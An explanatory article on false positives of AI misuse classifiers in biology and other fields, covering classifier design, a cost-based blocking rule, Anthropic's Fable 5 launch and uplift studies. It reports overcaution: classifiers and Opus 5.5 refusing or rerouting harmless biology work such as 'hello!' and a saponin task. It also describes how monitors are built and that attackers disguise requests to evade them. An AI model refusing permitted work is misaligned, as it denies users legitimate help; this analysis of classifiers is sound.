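# False positives of AI misuse classifiers in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI safety research

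## What misuse classifiers are and what counts as a false positive

A misuse classifier is an automated system that checks what people ask an AI model, what the model answers, or both, and blocks content that the developer prohibits. It works separately from the model's own judgement about what to answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run such classifiers on their public products, mainly to keep the models from helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The classifiers are usually AI models themselves, smaller and cheaper to run than the model they monitor. They sometimes miss prohibited content, and they sometimes block a request that the developer's own rules allow, which is called a false positive.

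These mistakes land mostly on people whose work lies close to a prohibited subject. Four fields matter most, and in each of them harmless questions share a vocabulary with harmful ones:

- Biology: "Why does the live measles vaccine not give people measles?"
- Chemistry: "Which part of the blood-pressure drug captopril attaches to its target?"
- Cybersecurity: "Could someone slip a database command through the login form in my code?"
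- AI research: "Why did the error of my small language model jump halfway through training?"

Anthropic treats chemistry and biology as one area. Blocked requests in either go to the same weaker model, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for one of its most capable models. AI research differs from the other areas because the motive for restricting it is partly commercial. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, includes in this category requests that could help build competing AI models, which the company's terms restrict.

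### Why developers added them in 2025

Earlier Claude models had weaker classifiers. Anthropic introduced stricter ones with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under a voluntary policy that ties each model's safeguards to its dangerous capabilities. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 had in fact crossed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same reason in Billy Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter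 Safeguards at Anthropic*. Kaplan also described trials of "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources would give. In those trials, Opus 4 improved novices' performance significantly more than Google search or earlier models did.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" capability for biological risk, and took this to mean that the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. But OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, that it had no definitive evidence of such help and had chosen the classification as a precaution.

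Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on a risk they could not exclude, and both expected to block some innocent users as a result. Anthropic called false positives inevitable in any classifier system. OpenAI tuned its monitors for high recall, to catch as many of the dangerous interactions as possible, and accepted lower precision, the share of flagged interactions that really are dangerous. It added that the safeguards would sometimes prevent safe uses by accident. OpenAI still ran misuse monitors on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and acknowledged that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

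### The path of one question

Suppose a student asks a guarded model the measles question. The correct answer, that the vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus, is standard textbook material.

The first check happens before the model writes anything. On Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including the student's question, attached files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. An attached virology paper can therefore cause a block even when the question alone would not.

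Developers often split the checking into two stages, the first of which uses less compute. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier sorts biology from everything else. The measles question is about biology, so it goes on to a second monitor, a slower reasoning model that compares the content with OpenAI's list of threat categories. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-stage design at Anthropic. The first stage can be very sensitive because an alarm there only sends the exchange on for a closer look. If the second stage clears the question, the first alarm doesn't affect the student and shouldn't be counted as a false positive.

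If the question passes, the model starts to answer, and checking continues while it writes. Anthropic's newer classifiers examine the answer in small batches of text. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave two of its three GPT-5.6 models a classifier that monitors the numerical activity inside the model. When that activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses delivery and a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms harm, the answer ends. Otherwise the text resumes, and the student sees at most a short delay.

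The student may get an answer, only part of one, or nothing. The system may also use a fallback, passing the blocked request to a less capable model. Fallback is the default in Anthropic's own apps. A biology question blocked on Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, and the student sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn off the switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Companies that build their own products on Claude have to configure fallback. Otherwise they receive a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio" or "cyber". A few kinds of request have no recommended fallback, including attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning.

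The weaker model's answer to the measles question is probably just as good. But a false positive early in a long session can determine which model answers everything after it. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may cause another block because the classifiers still check the original question. For companies using automatic fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model.

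### Request, answer or both

Classifiers differ in how much of the conversation they examine. An input classifier examines only the request, an output classifier examines only the answer, and an exchange classifier examines the answer together with the request. Anthropic's original design paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first assesses the request by itself and then checks the answer as the model generates it.

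Input and output classifiers can each wrongly flag an honest user because they process only half of the exchange. An input classifier evaluates the measles question without the answer, which could be two sentences from a textbook or a laboratory procedure. An output classifier lacks the question, so it may flag a paragraph about weakening a virus when a student only asked how a childhood vaccine works. An exchange classifier processes both, which ought to help with both problems, but Cunningham and colleagues adopted it because some attackers had found ways to make harmful answers look innocent when separated from the request. Before comparing the old and new systems, they set both to refuse the same share of a public collection of ordinary chats. Their experiment therefore shows that the exchange classifier stops more attacks at an equal level of refusals, but it was not designed to measure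 whether the extra context reduces false positives.

### Classifier blocks and model refusals

A model can also be trained to decline requests itself, which is called a model refusal. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. On dual-use topics, this training often produces a vague, high-level answer instead of an outright refusal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers would be less likely to fail on the same requests. In its account of Astra's protections against cyber abuse, OpenAI lists refusals, classifiers and a slower analysis of past conversations. This analysis can lead to a ban, but it happens too late to stop the answer.

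The layers are hard for users to tell apart. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide published by Anthropic, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish classifier blocks from model refusals but note that both reach the customer's software marked "refusal". The category label identifies the classifier responsible, but it can be empty, and a person using a chat app may see only that the model has not helped.

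Classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself need different fixes. Retraining a classifier doesn't change the model's own tendency to refuse. Only classifiers trigger Anthropic's automatic fallback to a weaker model, so a researcher gets no second answer when the model itself declines a request. An outside tester who counts unanswered questions measures the combined effect of all the layers, and can't attribute the total to the classifier without further evidence.

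### The four possible outcomes

The words "positive" and "negative" come from medical testing, where a positive result means the test detected what it was designed to detect. Here, a positive is a block. The developer's rules for the content determine whether the block is a true or a false positive.

| | The classifier blocks | The classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules restrict the content** | True positive: the block is correct | False negative: restricted content reaches the user |
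| **The rules allow the content** | False positive: an allowed request is stopped | True negative: the user gets the answer |

The student's question belongs in the bottom row under any rules that permit general education. The result is a true negative if the system delivers the answer and a false positive if it blocks the question, even when the fallback model then explains the vaccine well.

Anthropic has published some clear cases from its own systems. In 2025 it wrote that Opus 4's new safeguards were not meant to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, but that they often did. Some of those failures may have been refusals by the model, because the remark concerned the safeguards as a whole and the classifiers then covered only biological weapons, not chemical ones like sarin. Requests unrelated to weapons can also trigger a filter.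 According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, that model's filters could react to apparently random strings of characters, including the identifiers that programmers' tools assign to saved versions of code, because such strings resemble disguised messages. Anthropic also wrote there that it did not intend the filters to block general scientific discussion or educational content.

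### When a block on honest work is not an error

The table sorts requests by the rules and leaves out the intentions of the person asking. This omission causes most of the confusion about false positives in research.

A virologist at a vaccine institute might ask why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed. The work is legal and useful, but OpenAI names troubleshooting such an experiment as an example of the dual-use help that its GPT-5.6 monitors restrict, beyond what the model itself refuses. The question therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and blocking it is a true positive. A better term is "intended block", meaning a block on legitimate research that falls within the range the developer chose to restrict. If the same virologist asked for a general account of how respiratory viruses enter cells, a block would be a false positive, even though the person, the project and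 the experience of being turned away would be the same. OpenAI classed general scientific explanations as low-risk in the scheme it published with ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology expressly includes work for beneficial purposes, such as vaccines and therapeutic research. The reason, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains at more length, is that the same technical steps serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the development of captopril began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe their task as ordinary research, and a classifier can judge only the text. Turning away a vaccine researcher can therefore count as a "true positive". That is a strange name for it, and it is fair to object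 to the rules on these grounds. A developer could respond by changing the rules or by giving vetted researchers access with looser classifiers, but retraining the classifier to follow the existing rules more faithfully would not help the virologist.

Some blocks don't fit neatly into either kind. Anthropic blocks some content that it considers very likely benign so as not to miss harmful content that resembles it, and calls this a safety margin. Although the margin is deliberate, the company describes blocks within it as false positives, presumably because it doesn't want to restrict the requests themselves. It used the term in the same way for the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, when it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and expected many false positives. In this usage, even a block that the developer fully foresaw counts as a false positive if the developer would have allowed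 the request had its classifier been able to tell it apart reliably from a harmful one.

The number of false positives therefore depends on what a developer chooses to restrict as well as on how good its classifier is. If a company extends its rules to cover all of virology, many blocks that were errors become intended blocks, and its false-positive figures improve even though virologists get no more answers than before. Outsiders can check for this only if they know the rules. OpenAI's public document for GPT-5.6 gives examples of restricted biology, but OpenAI shared the exact wording of the policy with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the safeguards, as part of the institute's privileged access. A virologist whose question is blocked often cannot find out whether the block was intended or an error.

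## Deciding which biology questions to block

A developer deciding which biology questions to block doesn't know who is asking or what they will do with the answer, so it may mistakenly help an attacker or turn away a student. A simple rule from decision theory helps explain why a company might knowingly block a great many harmless questions.

### The blocking rule

Take a single request. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, L the loss from answering it if it is harmful, and C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Answering then has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

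p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by L + C gives the rule:

block when p > C / (L + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful block wastes $10 of a user's time and that answering a harmful request does $10 million of damage on average. The threshold for blocking is then 10 / 10,000,010, or about one in a million. A developer should then be willing to block nearly a million honest users to stop one attacker, because a million wrongful blocks would cost $10 million, the same as one harmful answer.

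L is only $10 million for a biological attack because it is an average, and most attempts would come to nothing. An answer that raises the chance of a $100 billion epidemic by one in 10,000 has an expected loss of $10 million. L also depends on uplift, because it counts only the damage that the answer adds. If the attacker could get 99% of the same help from a textbook or another company's model, L falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to about one in 10,000, so many questions that were worth blocking before should now be answered.

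Doubt about what a model can do weakens the case for blocking a question less than one might expect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model adds nothing to an attacker's abilities and a 10% chance that a harmful answer costs $100 million. The expected cost of a harmful answer is still $10 million. Jared Kaplan made this argument without numbers when he told Perrigo that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" with Opus 4.

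Falling back to a weaker model lowers C. If the weaker model's answer is worth $9 of the original $10, a wrongful block costs only $1 and the threshold drops to about one in ten million. A company with a good fallback model therefore has reason to block more. The loss varies widely between users, though. A student loses almost nothing, while a chemist who needs the strongest model to design a drug might lose $1,000 worth of work, which would put that chemist's threshold near one in 10,000. The fallback model also answers the attacker, so a block prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model would have enabled. Fallback works best when the weaker model is nearly as good on harmless questions and much worse on dangerous tasks.

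A classifier can't work out p for each person, so in practice p is the share of harmful requests in a group of requests it can't tell apart. Suppose 10 million requests look alike to the classifier and 20 of them come from attackers. That is two in a million, above the original threshold, so the developer blocks all 10 million. If a better classifier can separate out 9 million of these requests, with only one from an attacker, that group falls well below the threshold and can go through. The remaining million, with 19 from attackers, stay blocked. The developer has cut its blocks by 90% without changing its view of the danger. Anthropic's safety margin consists of requests that classifiers can't yet separate in this way.

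Nobody knows the true value of p, and Anthropic's announcements about blocking biology questions give no figures for L or C. Once a developer allows a topic, some attackers will rephrase their requests to fit it, which raises p among the requests that get through. The rule can therefore identify which facts should move the boundary, but not where the boundary belongs.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic reasoned along these lines, without giving numbers, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted organisations. Before the release, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it was no longer certain this was enough.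 It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For the time being, it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model.

According to the announcement, safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists triggered them, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

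Complaints began within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, wrote in a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. In one session, the only input was "hello!", and there were no project files or tool results to explain the switch. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 to work on laboratory management software unrelated to research.

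The blocking was also inconsistent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. A small test on seconds0.pages.dev found that the classifier blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of virology questions, the opposite of what blocking based on risk would produce.

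An attacker gains nothing from a definition of protein, so no plausible L could justify blocking that question if the classifier could recognise it as a request for a definition. Anthropic had in effect put nearly all of biology into one group, so the textbook questions were blocked along with requests about redesigning viruses.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that some harmless requests would be blocked at first and that the company was working on improvements. After the complaints, a spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn that the safeguards were too strict and said Anthropic was working to reduce false positives for biological research. In August the company said it had judged the possible harm from misuse to be worse than frustrating legitimate biology users.

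The marketing added to the frustration. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a product promoted for drug discovery that rerouted questions about biological and chemical research to an older model. Anthropic's launch announcement reported impressive results in drug design, including a roughly tenfold speed-up of some steps, but the company's scientists had obtained them with Mythos 5. A pharmaceutical chemist who tried the same work in Fable 5 would have received answers from Opus 4.8.

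These complaints are about the model's first few days. On 12 June a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to both.

### The August 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 6 August. Before that, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier constitution, the written rules that list allowed and restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. At launch, the original classifier had covered biology so broadly that it could treat interpreting a blood test like any other biology request. The new rules had to state that this was allowed and define where ordinary medicine and teaching ended and restricted research began.

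The company then asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment on the changes. It produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

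Anthropic's diagram of the change arranges content from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with the safety margin and then dual-use content in between. The launch classifier's boundary was far to the left, so it blocked even requests that were almost certainly harmless. The August boundary is further right, but the classifier still blocks some of the safety margin, and Anthropic expects false positives there to continue.

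The rewritten blocking rule resembles the better classifier that separated 9 million harmless requests from the rest, and Anthropic presented it as an improvement in telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. But the fall in blocks could also come from tolerating more risk. Anthropic said the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful requests but did not publish a figure for how many it misses, so the size of any trade-off is unknown.

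The update let people ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and let healthcare professionals get more help with clinical tasks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described it as reopening biology on Anthropic's top model, which is true for medical students but hardly true for virologists. Anthropic still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it considers dual-use, to a weaker model. Its help page also lists drug design and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

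The fallback model for blocked biology questions had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release of Opus 5, reported that the model doesn't reroute biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in biology than Fable 5. So a researcher blocked on Fable 5 could usually still get an answer, and from a better model than in June.

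### What later releases changed

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, kept the August boundary. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* restated the 85% figure as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower description than in August. Questions about life sciences research and development would still go to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards at the same time to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, but it made no similar change for biological research on Fable. It directed professionals to an access programme for Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards designed for their work.

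Anthropic had also tested whether Mythos 5.1 needed tighter restrictions. The model was more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology, but the company judged that it still fell short of the next risk tier in its safety policy, and therefore kept the existing safeguards. The arrangement stayed the same with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone, and invites biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos.

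The larger change came one tier down, between Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who both work on the genomics of infection, gave several models a research task about saponin (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). This soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells, which lets a laboratory remove the patient's DNA from a sample and find a pathogen's DNA more easily. Opus 5 completed the task, but Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. According to a notice Constantinides had received from Opus 5.5, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and these could sometimes flag work close to biology research.

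Anthropic may have tightened the safeguards because its cheaper model had overtaken a restricted one on at least one biology task. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores on a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that attach to chosen targets. Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of a few weeks earlier, scored 79.1%. If Anthropic considers a level of ability too dangerous to offer without restrictions on Fable, it can hardly offer the same ability unrestricted on Opus. Researchers who had relied on Opus to answer questions blocked elsewhere lose that option.

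One refusal isn't enough to establish how often Opus 5.5 blocks legitimate work. Constantinides also found earlier Opus models erratic. In a single week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. Still, the saponin case is easy to interpret under the blocking rule. As models in the lower tier improve, L rises for them too, and unless their classifiers become more precise, the boundary spreads to models that people had been using without trouble.

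### The case for wide blocking

Anthropic's main defence of the June boundary, which it gave in August, is that the alternative was to delay Fable 5's general release by weeks or months while the safeguards improved. Most people use the model for things other than biology, and they got it sooner with almost no downside. Biologists lost nothing they had before, since Opus 4.8 remained available.

This is a good argument for releasing the model with a wide block rather than not releasing it, but a weaker one for making biologists wait. Anthropic gave its existing cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted, on launch day. For biology, it promised that some researchers and companies could join an access programme in the coming weeks. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the company had enrolled the first participants but had not yet opened the programme to the wider field.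 Earlier access for vetted biologists would have reduced the disruption from the wide block without changing what it covered.

Attackers can also pass off their requests as ordinary research, most easily in the topics that professional biologists care about. As evidence that capable attackers exist, Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which found that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This supports restricting virology more than restricting high-school biology. A state programme already employs trained scientists and can run freely downloadable models on its own computers, so the relevant L for such an attacker is what Fable would add to those resources, which may be a lot or very little.

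The case therefore depends heavily on uplift. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift and could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The launch announcement describes a test in which models had to predict how a genetic modification would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use these viruses to carry genetic material into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied candidates whose results were unpublished, so the models could not have recalled the answers. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

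That is strong evidence of scientific ability, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. It falls far short of showing that someone could make one. Anthropic itself noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

A later exercise came closer to measuring practical help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results from the safety document for Mythos 5.2. Teams worked for 16 hours on scientific scenarios. In one scenario, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If these estimates are roughly right, the restricted model saves skilled people nearly twice as much time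 as the tier below, a large enough gap to make fallback worthwhile.

The exercise also exposed serious weaknesses. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the safety document describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. The time savings are based on participants' and graders' estimates of what people would have managed without the model, which a controlled trial can observe directly.

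### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute when nothing blocked them.

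The participants worked independently in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless carrier of the type used in gene therapy. After practising with pipettes, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. They also had to measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

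Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but that gap fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI who succeeded at this task tended to do so about six days sooner. The AI group also tended to get further across the whole sequence, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

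Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the data to also combine the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. AI could therefore have made them somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

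These results bear fairly directly on Anthropic's 2025 decision to turn on stricter classifiers for Opus 4 as a precaution against uplift to novices. Anthropic did so only weeks before the trial, which included the Opus 4 series among its models. The trial found no dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people in the internet group completed the core tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

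A modest effect can also matter if the possible damage is large enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice without AI has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 1.42 adds an expected loss of $420,000, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds about $1.6 million. If a wrongful block still costs $10, the threshold for blocking would be about one in 42,000 or one in 162,000, respectively. Both are far more permissive than one in a million, but would still justify turning away many honest people. The calculation is rough because an attack involves many tasks and the estimate covers only one, but it shows why a small effect doesn't by itself mean the classifiers are unjustified.

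The trial is much weaker evidence about Fable, because it tested models from mid-2025 and newer models may not share some of their failures. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein binder designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with 10 to 15% typically in the field. Designing a binder is a different job from guiding a beginner through an experiment, but the result suggests that the models' technical advice has improved. Hong and colleagues warned against using their estimate as a worst case for frontier models. They also noted that novices will get better at using AI, and that developers can connect models to specialised tools.

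The trial also tested beginners, so it can't show how much uplift a model would give the attackers Anthropic said it was concerned about when it launched Fable 5 in 2026. Those attackers are well-resourced and can hire trained scientists. Uplift could be larger for experts than for novices, because experts can discard a model's bad suggestions and use the good ones, while a novice may not notice when an answer is wrong. It could also be smaller, because experts know more to begin with.

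The participants in the trial also had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials, so their success rates overstate what they could have done alone. Anthropic argues that getting materials and equipment is becoming less of an obstacle, because synthetic DNA is getting cheaper and standard kits and equipment are easier to buy. If so, lack of knowledge becomes a larger part of what holds attackers back, and a model that supplies that knowledge becomes more dangerous.

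### Help from other models

The loss L also depends on what an attacker can get from models with no classifier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. When bede.im compared models on the saponin question, all four open-weight models answered it. Quick, who wrote the question and is an expert in the technique, graded the answers. The best open-weight answers scored 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5, and one of them cost five cents.

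For that question, the block on Opus 5.5 seems to have caused only inconvenience. An attacker who had a use for saponin could have found an equally good answer elsewhere within minutes. If the same were true throughout biology, L would be close to zero and broad blocking would be very hard to defend.

However, one harmless question can't establish that. Anthropic is worried about tasks in which its strongest models are ahead of everything else, such as designing new proteins or predicting the properties of modified viruses. For these tasks, the relevant comparison is between Mythos-class models and the best open-weight models, and the result will change as open-weight models improve. A restriction that made sense in June 2026 could become pointless once anyone can download a model with the same ability. A developer should therefore review its restrictions when its competitors release models,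 as well as when it releases its own.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI decides what to restrict mainly by the kind of help requested, allowing general explanations but restricting detailed practical help on dual-use topics. Anthropic's restrictions for Fable depend more on subject matter.

The two companies can therefore treat the same person differently. OpenAI's rules allow a student's general question about how respiratory viruses enter cells. On Fable, it counts as a virology question and may go to a weaker model, depending on whether the classifier treats it as education or research. Both companies restrict a virologist's question about why an experiment failed, but Anthropic's fallback model may still answer it, whereas a confirmed block on GPT-5.6 stops the answer.

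The blocking rule is one possible explanation for this pattern. A legitimate user loses more when a block ends the answer than when another capable model takes over, so C is higher and a narrower boundary makes sense. Anthropic can justify restricting whole subjects on Fable only because most people lose little when Opus answers instead. That justification weakens as the classifiers on Opus become stricter.

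OpenAI describes its approach to dual-use cases as conservative on the help page for its life-science access programme, and acknowledges there that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. It offers more detailed answers on dual-use topics only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do.

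## How classifiers are built and tuned to block less

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first published method for building software that recognises restricted content. A year later the company revised it as Constitutional Classifiers++, the two-stage system introduced earlier. Both papers give refusal rates for successive versions, so readers can tell which changes reduced wrongful blocks and which mainly reduced the computing power the system needs.

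### From written rules to a trained classifier

Building a classifier starts with its constitution, which lists restricted and allowed content. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. Its restricted list covers obtaining, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its allowed list is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of baking, wastewater treatment and school laboratory exercises. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the simpler example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

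Some of the allowed entries have nothing to do with chemistry. A few use words from the restricted list in innocent contexts, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up agricultural production, presumably to train the classifier not to treat those words alone as evidence of misuse. Others are crimes, including phishing and counterfeiting money. They count as "harmless" here because this classifier is meant to catch only one kind of misuse, and flagging other kinds would make it block more than its rules require.

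An AI model then writes the training examples. Anthropic used a model trained to help with any request, so that it would not refuse to write harmful examples. The model wrote requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these to create more examples, and added ordinary questions collected from contractors. An early training set contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

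Finally, the researchers trained a language model to tell the two groups apart. They got better results when they started with a model trained only to predict text than with a finished assistant. An assistant has already been trained on a concept of harm and may treat any talk of explosives as dangerous, whereas these rules cover only explosives connected with chemical weapons.

The allowed list matters as much as the restricted one. When Sharma and colleagues included training examples based on the allowed list, the classifier's robustness to attacks improved by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch harmful requests because a classifier trained on little harmless chemistry gives much of it high scores. The developer then has to set a lenient cut-off to avoid blocking all of it, which lets more harmful requests through.

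Developers can also use the list to correct mistakes. In early experiments, the researchers found which harmless topics a classifier was blocking, added them to the allowed list and retrained the classifier, and false positives fell. Anthropic took the same approach when it rewrote the biology rules for Fable 5 in August 2026, and it says users' reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its classifiers.

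Training on generated benign prompts works less well close to the boundary between allowed and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues had a model write "benign" prompts in the style of attacks, but many were so similar to restricted content that they made the training data noisy, and the researchers left them out of the improved version. A virologist's questions are often this close to the boundary, and even the people labeling them may disagree about what the rules allow.

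### Scores and thresholds

A trained classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer sets. The table below shows invented scores for eight requests.

| Request | Under the rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make cheese? | Allowed | 0.02 |
| Why does the measles vaccine not give people measles? | Allowed | 0.15 |
| Which part of captopril attaches to its target? | Allowed | 0.30 |
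| A restricted request in vague language | Restricted | 0.45 |
| A graduate exam question about how nerve-agent antidotes work | Allowed | 0.55 |
| A safety officer's question about storing a toxic chemical | Allowed | 0.70 |
| A restricted request in technical language | Restricted | 0.80 |
| A restricted request in plain language | Restricted | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the system blocks nobody by mistake but catches only one of the three restricted requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 catches a second but wrongly blocks the safety officer. At 0.4, the system catches all three, but the exam question becomes another false positive. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch nothing more and would also block the captopril and measles questions.

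Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but retraining can reduce both. If a better classifier scored the vague restricted request at 0.75 and the two difficult harmless ones below 0.5, a threshold of 0.6 would sort all eight requests correctly.

The classifier's scores overstate the chance that a real request is harmful, because half of its training examples were harmful, while almost all real traffic is harmless. Suppose that nine out of ten training examples with a score of 0.9 were harmful. If only one in 100,000 real requests is harmful, a real request with that score has about a one in 11,000 chance of being harmful. Under the earlier illustrative threshold of one in a million, a developer should still block at that score, even though more than 99.9% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

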